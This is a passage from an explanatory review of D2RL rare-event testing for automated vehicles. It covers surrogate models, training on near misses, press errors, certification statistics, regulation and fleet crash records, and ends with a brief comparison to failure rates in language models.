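To decide which moments are critical, testers must predict how the car under test will react. They usually can't see inside its software, so they use a stand-in, called a surrogate model. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024; Feng is corresponding author) examines what happens when the stand-in is wrong. It applies the group's 2021 method, the forerunner of D2RL, to a simulated overtaking manoeuvre with three vehicles.

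When the surrogate drove more cautiously than the real test subject, the estimate did not settle on the true crash rate. The surrogate safely handled some situations in which the real car would crash, so the altered traffic rarely produced them, as in the earlier braking example. Averaging three surrogates, with normal, aggressive and conservative driving styles, gave the right crash rate for all three cars tested, 27 to 36 times faster than driving in unaltered traffic.

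A form of dense learning then adjusted the mix of surrogates for each car, concentrating on critical situations where the car and the surrogates differed most. This raised the gain to between 43 and 46 times. Learning the mix took 35,000 to 49,000 tests per car, few compared with the 1.5 to 3.7 million still needed for the estimate. The task was unusually easy for one car because one of the surrogates was an exact copy of it, and the program gave that surrogate 95% of the weight.

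The gains are far smaller than the factor of about 2,000 in the 2023 highway tests, though the traffic situation and the method differ. The method also works only if the surrogates together cover every critical state of the car, which testers can't confirm for software they can't inspect. Yang and colleagues list two further limits: they divided speeds, distances and actions into discrete steps, and they adapted only the choice of tests, not the analysis of the results.

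### Training the car itself

The altered traffic in the 2023 tests also produced many near misses, which Feng and colleagues left for later work on training. The group's 2026 paper in *Nature Communications* takes up that work and tries to make testing and training improve each other, as Feng had predicted they would. The work was well under way by July 2024, when the code went online as *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles"* (2024).

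The stagnation in the title seems to be what Liu calls the seesaw problem. Developers find a fault, train the software on variations of it, and later discover that it has returned in another form or that new faults have appeared. Liu told University of Michigan Engineering that training works better on crashes and near misses together than on crashes alone. In simulated tests, near misses are a thousand times more common than crashes, and each shows a car getting out of danger. A network trained only on crashes learns what to avoid but gets few examples of what to do instead. This agrees with Liu and Feng's 2022 preprint.

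The Center for Connected and Automated Transportation (2026), a University of Michigan centre that helped fund the work, writes that the system generates such situations in simulation and prioritises the most valuable ones. The 90% improvement in safety performance comes from tests at Mcity, though a picture caption on the engineering school's page gives it as "up to 90%". The university gives no crash rate from before or after the training, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. If the figure means 90% fewer crashes, a car that started with ten times the human crash rate would now match human drivers, but one that started with a hundred times the human rate would still crash ten times as often as they do.

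The 2023 promise about training has partly come true for cars, since dense learning made the driving software safer. But Feng had predicted accelerated training, and the 90% figure measures how safe the car became, not how much time or data the training saved. The university's other figure, a 99.9% cut in test miles, corresponds to the thousandfold gain in the earlier work on testing.

A car trained and tested against the same model of traffic can learn the habits of that model's drivers, in which case its measured crash rate will fall further than its crash rate on real roads. Moving the test to Mcity guards against errors in the simulated steering and brakes, but if the traffic there is virtual, as it was in 2023, the other drivers still come from the simulator. Testing the trained car in traffic that another team had modelled from different recordings would be a stronger check.

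## Press coverage, expert response and the question of certification

*Nature* put the D2RL paper on its cover in March 2023, ran a News and Views article alongside it, and covered it in a podcast episode, *How to make driverless cars safer*. Most of the press coverage correctly explained the basic idea, that simulated traffic full of danger makes testing faster. The most common mistake was to say that the researchers had trained the AI in the car under test, when they had trained the network that directs the background vehicles. ZDNET's *This machine learning project could help jumpstart self-driving cars again* says the team fed crash data into a network "used to train the autonomous vehicle". Hope (2023) places the networks "on the real AVs" in *Bad Driving Used to Test Driverless Cars*, an article for IoT World Today. Tsinghua University credits the method with making the test car's decisions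 faster and more accurate.

The Michigan press release probably caused some of this confusion. It refers to networks "that make maneuver decisions" without saying whose manoeuvres, and adds that dangerous situations are needed to train vehicles better. The mistake matters because it confuses measuring a car's safety faster with improving the car. ZDNET also reports Liu's estimate that a few thousand miles, instead of tens of millions, might now be enough to train a car like Waymo's, but the 2023 paper contains no experiment on training a car.

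Accounts differ on the size of the saving. University of Michigan Engineering's headline gives a factor of one thousand for time and cost, but its text gives a 99.99% cut in test miles, which is a factor of ten thousand. Hope uses 99.9%, which matches a factor of one thousand. DBusiness' *U-M Taps AI to Make Autonomous Vehicle Testing 99% More Efficient* implies a factor of only one hundred, if its figure refers to the cut in miles. None of the paper's experiments gave a gain near ten thousand. One thousand is the fairest single figure because it is closest to the gains in the simulations based on recorded driving, though it applies to the number of tests, not their cost.

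Hope also writes that the virtual cars learned "to only demonstrate dangerously bad driving", but they drive normally nearly all the time. Singularity Hub mentions deer, cyclists and pedestrians, but the only moving hazards in the paper were vehicles. The most careful account on this point is Bates's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*, written for the US National Science Foundation, which helped fund the research. Bates reports that the team varied only moving objects and road geometry, although he too once refers to training networks "for AVs".

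The claim about medicine and aerospace received almost no scrutiny. Hope and DBusiness printed Feng's quotation from the press release, and Bates paraphrased the same idea. ZDNET left it out. Neither Hope nor Bates quoted anyone who builds medical robots or certifies aircraft, so both repeated the prediction without adding evidence for it.

### What outside researchers have said

*Nature*'s podcast and the university releases brought the work to a wide audience, but detailed independent assessments are hard to find. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning (D2RL) as evidence that learning-based methods can expose failures in self-driving cars. This single sentence in a review of earlier work fairly summarizes the original paper's accident-generating task but does not address its crash-rate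 estimates. Among the critics, neither Capito and colleagues nor the Tongji University researchers tested D2RL itself.

*Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), an outside replication of another learning-based testing method, found that the method did about as well as random testing. One reason was that it could earn high rewards on safety requirements that were almost impossible to violate. It also failed to recognise when traffic situations were similar, so it could not reuse what it had learned. D2RL should avoid both problems, since its reward depends on actual crashes and its neural network can generalise between similar situations. Still, the result is a good reason for an outside team to repeat the D2RL experiments.

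Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022) appeared a year before the *Nature* paper. In it, Anthony Corso, then executive director of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, describes three increasingly demanding aims for simulated testing: to find any failure, to find the most likely failures, and to estimate how probable failures are. Of nine available tools that he and his colleagues surveyed, only one estimated the probability of failure, which D2RL also does.

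Corso nevertheless considered methods that test a whole system at once "insufficient to put a formal stamp of approval on them just yet". He wanted researchers to test components such as perception separately and use what they learned to judge the whole system. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) similarly complain in *A survey of testing automated driving system* that most earlier surveys concentrate on whole-system tests in simulators and often overlook what each component needs. D2RL's track tests have this gap because they left out perception.

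Steven Shladover, a transport engineer, co-wrote the 2015 paper on California's rules that Feng and colleagues cite for "behavioral competency". His later opinion article in Scientific American, *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, does not discuss D2RL. He argues that developers should have to submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting, and that regulators should approve it before deployment. He wants the evidence to include numbers from supervised tests in real-world conditions. By that standard, a crash rate from simulated traffic could support an application but would not be enough on its own.

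### How much testing can prove

Feng and colleagues present their results as evidence for validation. They do not claim that D2RL can certify a car. Certification is a formal decision by an authority or accredited body that a system meets set requirements, and an authority that relied on test results alone would need a very large number of them. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence:

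$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million therefore takes three million trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes three billion. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to build up the three billion hours needed to show that they meet the aviation limit of one failure in a billion flight hours. A single failure would raise the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and if the software changed, the old hours might no longer count.

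Importance sampling can shorten this testing, but only for dangers that the testers know about. Suppose they could guarantee that no crash in the altered traffic would have a weight above *w*. Then *n* drives without a crash would show that the crash rate in the naturalistic model was below about 3*w*/*n*. In the paper's highway set-up, the average crash had a weight of one twenty-thousandth. If that were also the maximum, 150,000 drives without a crash would show a crash rate below one in a billion. But a crash from an overlooked hazard has a weight of about 1, so showing that such crashes are equally rare would still take three billion drives.

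### The case for rare-event testing and its limits

The best argument for a method like D2RL is that its tests are short enough to repeat. In IEEE Spectrum's 2019 article *Self-Driving Cars Learn About Road Hazards Through Augmented Reality*, Henry Liu and his Michigan colleague Yiheng Feng estimated that 500 cars might need ten years of road testing to gather enough miles, and that the work would start again with each new design. With D2RL, the Lincoln's highway-track test took a little over 600 km. A developer could run such a test after every major update and compare the new version with the old one. That comparison may be more trustworthy than either crash rate alone, since an error in the traffic model is likely to affect both versions similarly.

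Developers can also use a crash rate to judge how much each fault matters. Testing a car in a list of staged situations can show that it fails when another driver runs a red light, for example, but not how often it will meet such a driver.

Recent problems with driverless cars show why a low simulated crash rate isn't enough. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. The 2023 experiments did not include temporary changes to the road, such as roadworks. Waymo's cars also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, and driverless cars have got in the way of emergency crews. A car can do either without hitting anything, so a test that counts only crashes would not detect these failures.

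In 2019, Liu and Yiheng Feng gave two more examples of hazards that are hard to stage: a tree's shadow that confuses a car's sensors, and a manhole cover whose radar reflection looks like a truck's. The D2RL track tests could not have revealed either hazard.

A failure rate can also change sharply with the conditions, so a precise measurement under one set of conditions may not predict performance under another. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone that learned to navigate by reinforcement learning. It succeeded in every run under the original conditions, in 90% of runs with a new type of obstacle, and in 55% in heavy wind. Training it with wind raised its success rate in heavy wind to 95%.

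The same team, with funding from the US Army, combines these tests with a hazard analysis. Analysts divide the drone's task into parts and ask what would happen if it took an action too early, too late, in the wrong situation or not at all. This can reveal dangers that nobody had put into the simulator, but not how likely they are. Rare-event testing can then estimate their likelihood.

### What regulators ask for

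The United Nations forum that sets vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and keep monitoring their cars once they are on the road. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that a car must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that virtual tests must meet strict credibility criteria.

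These rules are built around the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that, under the draft, manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and road tests to argue that their system is free from unreasonable risk in the conditions it is designed for. The draft set no numerical limit on crashes. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

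A manufacturer could use a D2RL crash rate in such a case, and this seems the most realistic way for the method to enter regulation. The manufacturer would first have to persuade the authority that the simulated traffic was credible, and D2RL helps least with this. UN working groups are also discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in vehicle regulations more widely. GlobalAutoRegs lists "uncertainties and safety margins" among the issues the groups have yet to settle.

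In the United States, by contrast, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal safety standards have to be specific and objective. Sidley thought the country would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own law. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, plans to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars, with tests to measure them. In the story that Claims Journal carried, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle passes.

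The wording is almost the same as in the *Nature* paper, but fixed tests with a clear result suit Morrison's aim better. A D2RL crash rate is a statistical estimate, so a car close to the limit might pass on one run and fail on the next. Regulators could deal with this by requiring the upper end of the confidence interval to be below the limit, but this would fail some cars that are safe enough.

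In its March 2026 report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) describes research on tests that mix virtual and physical objects, much as the Michigan team did, and calls simulation a "complementary tool", but does not mention D2RL. Congress is considering the SELF DRIVE Act, which would require a safety case for each automated driving system. According to Smart Cities Dive, an early draft would have let manufacturers certify their own safety cases. In June 2026 the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) still described the act as the leading bill on the subject, but the responsible House committee had left major provisions on driverless cars out of the wider vehicle bill it passed.

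Mcity's safety assessment programme combines a driving test with set situations and a test that puts the car into simulated traffic to estimate its crash rate. The programme is closer to D2RL than anything in the UN or US rules. A regulator may consider an Mcity result as evidence, but the result does not certify the car.

### Crash records from driverless fleets

Driverless taxis' crash records now provide another kind of evidence. They need no model of traffic, and they cover everything the cars meet, including roadworks, bad weather and faulty sensors. The difficulty is again the small number of events. University of Michigan Engineering quotes an October 2022 Bloomberg article, which said that Waymo had driven 20 million miles and would still need to drive 25 times that distance for even a rough comparison with bus drivers' fatal crashes. By the 3/*n* rule, 20 million miles without a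 fatal crash would show only that the rate was below 15 per 100 million miles, compared with a human rate of about one.

The rate of less serious crashes can be estimated much sooner than the rate of fatal ones. By Shladover's figures in Scientific American, American drivers have a crash with injuries about once in 61,000 hours and a fatal one about once in 3.6 million. At those rates, thirty injury crashes would take 1.8 million hours of driving, and thirty fatal ones 108 million. ZDNET reports that Waymo's cars had 18 minor and two major "contact events" in their first million miles without a human monitor in the car. Twenty events are enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 37%, but two are far too few for a useful estimate of the rate of major ones.

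Collecting fleet records exposes the public to risk while the evidence builds up. The records also cover only past software and cities, so a company that updates its cars or moves to a snowier city can't assume that its old crash rate still applies. Developers can run simulated tests before an update, so they have good reason to use both simulation and fleet records. Fleet records could also check D2RL in a way that the 2023 track tests could not. If testers used D2RL to estimate the crash rate of a particular car in a particular city, and the fleet later crashed at about that rate, the traffic model would have passed a real-world test.

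### Medicine, aviation and language models

The same questions about evidence arise in the fields Feng named. Aviation authorities have long accepted that no test programme can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion flight hours, so they also examine how a manufacturer designed and checked a system. That examination is harder for an AI component, because engineers can't read a trained neural network line by line as they can ordinary software. Rare-event tests could add evidence about how the component behaves, but they would not replace the examination of its design.

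The US Food and Drug Administration can authorise a plan for future changes to a medical device's AI software when it authorises the device. In the plan, the manufacturer sets out what it will change and how it will test each change. A test that is practical for developers to repeat would suit such a plan well, once someone had built the probability model it needs.

Language models raise the problem in a different form, because even a tiny failure rate can mean many failures. At one failure per million replies, a service that gives a billion replies a day would fail a thousand times daily. *SCARCE* can quantify this risk without using D2RL, but the result holds only for the assumed mix of users. If hostile users cause nearly all the failures and their share of users rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the failure rate rises about tenfold even though the model has not changed.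 Hostile users can also search for prompts that cause failures and share them, which makes their behaviour harder to predict from past records than that of ordinary users.
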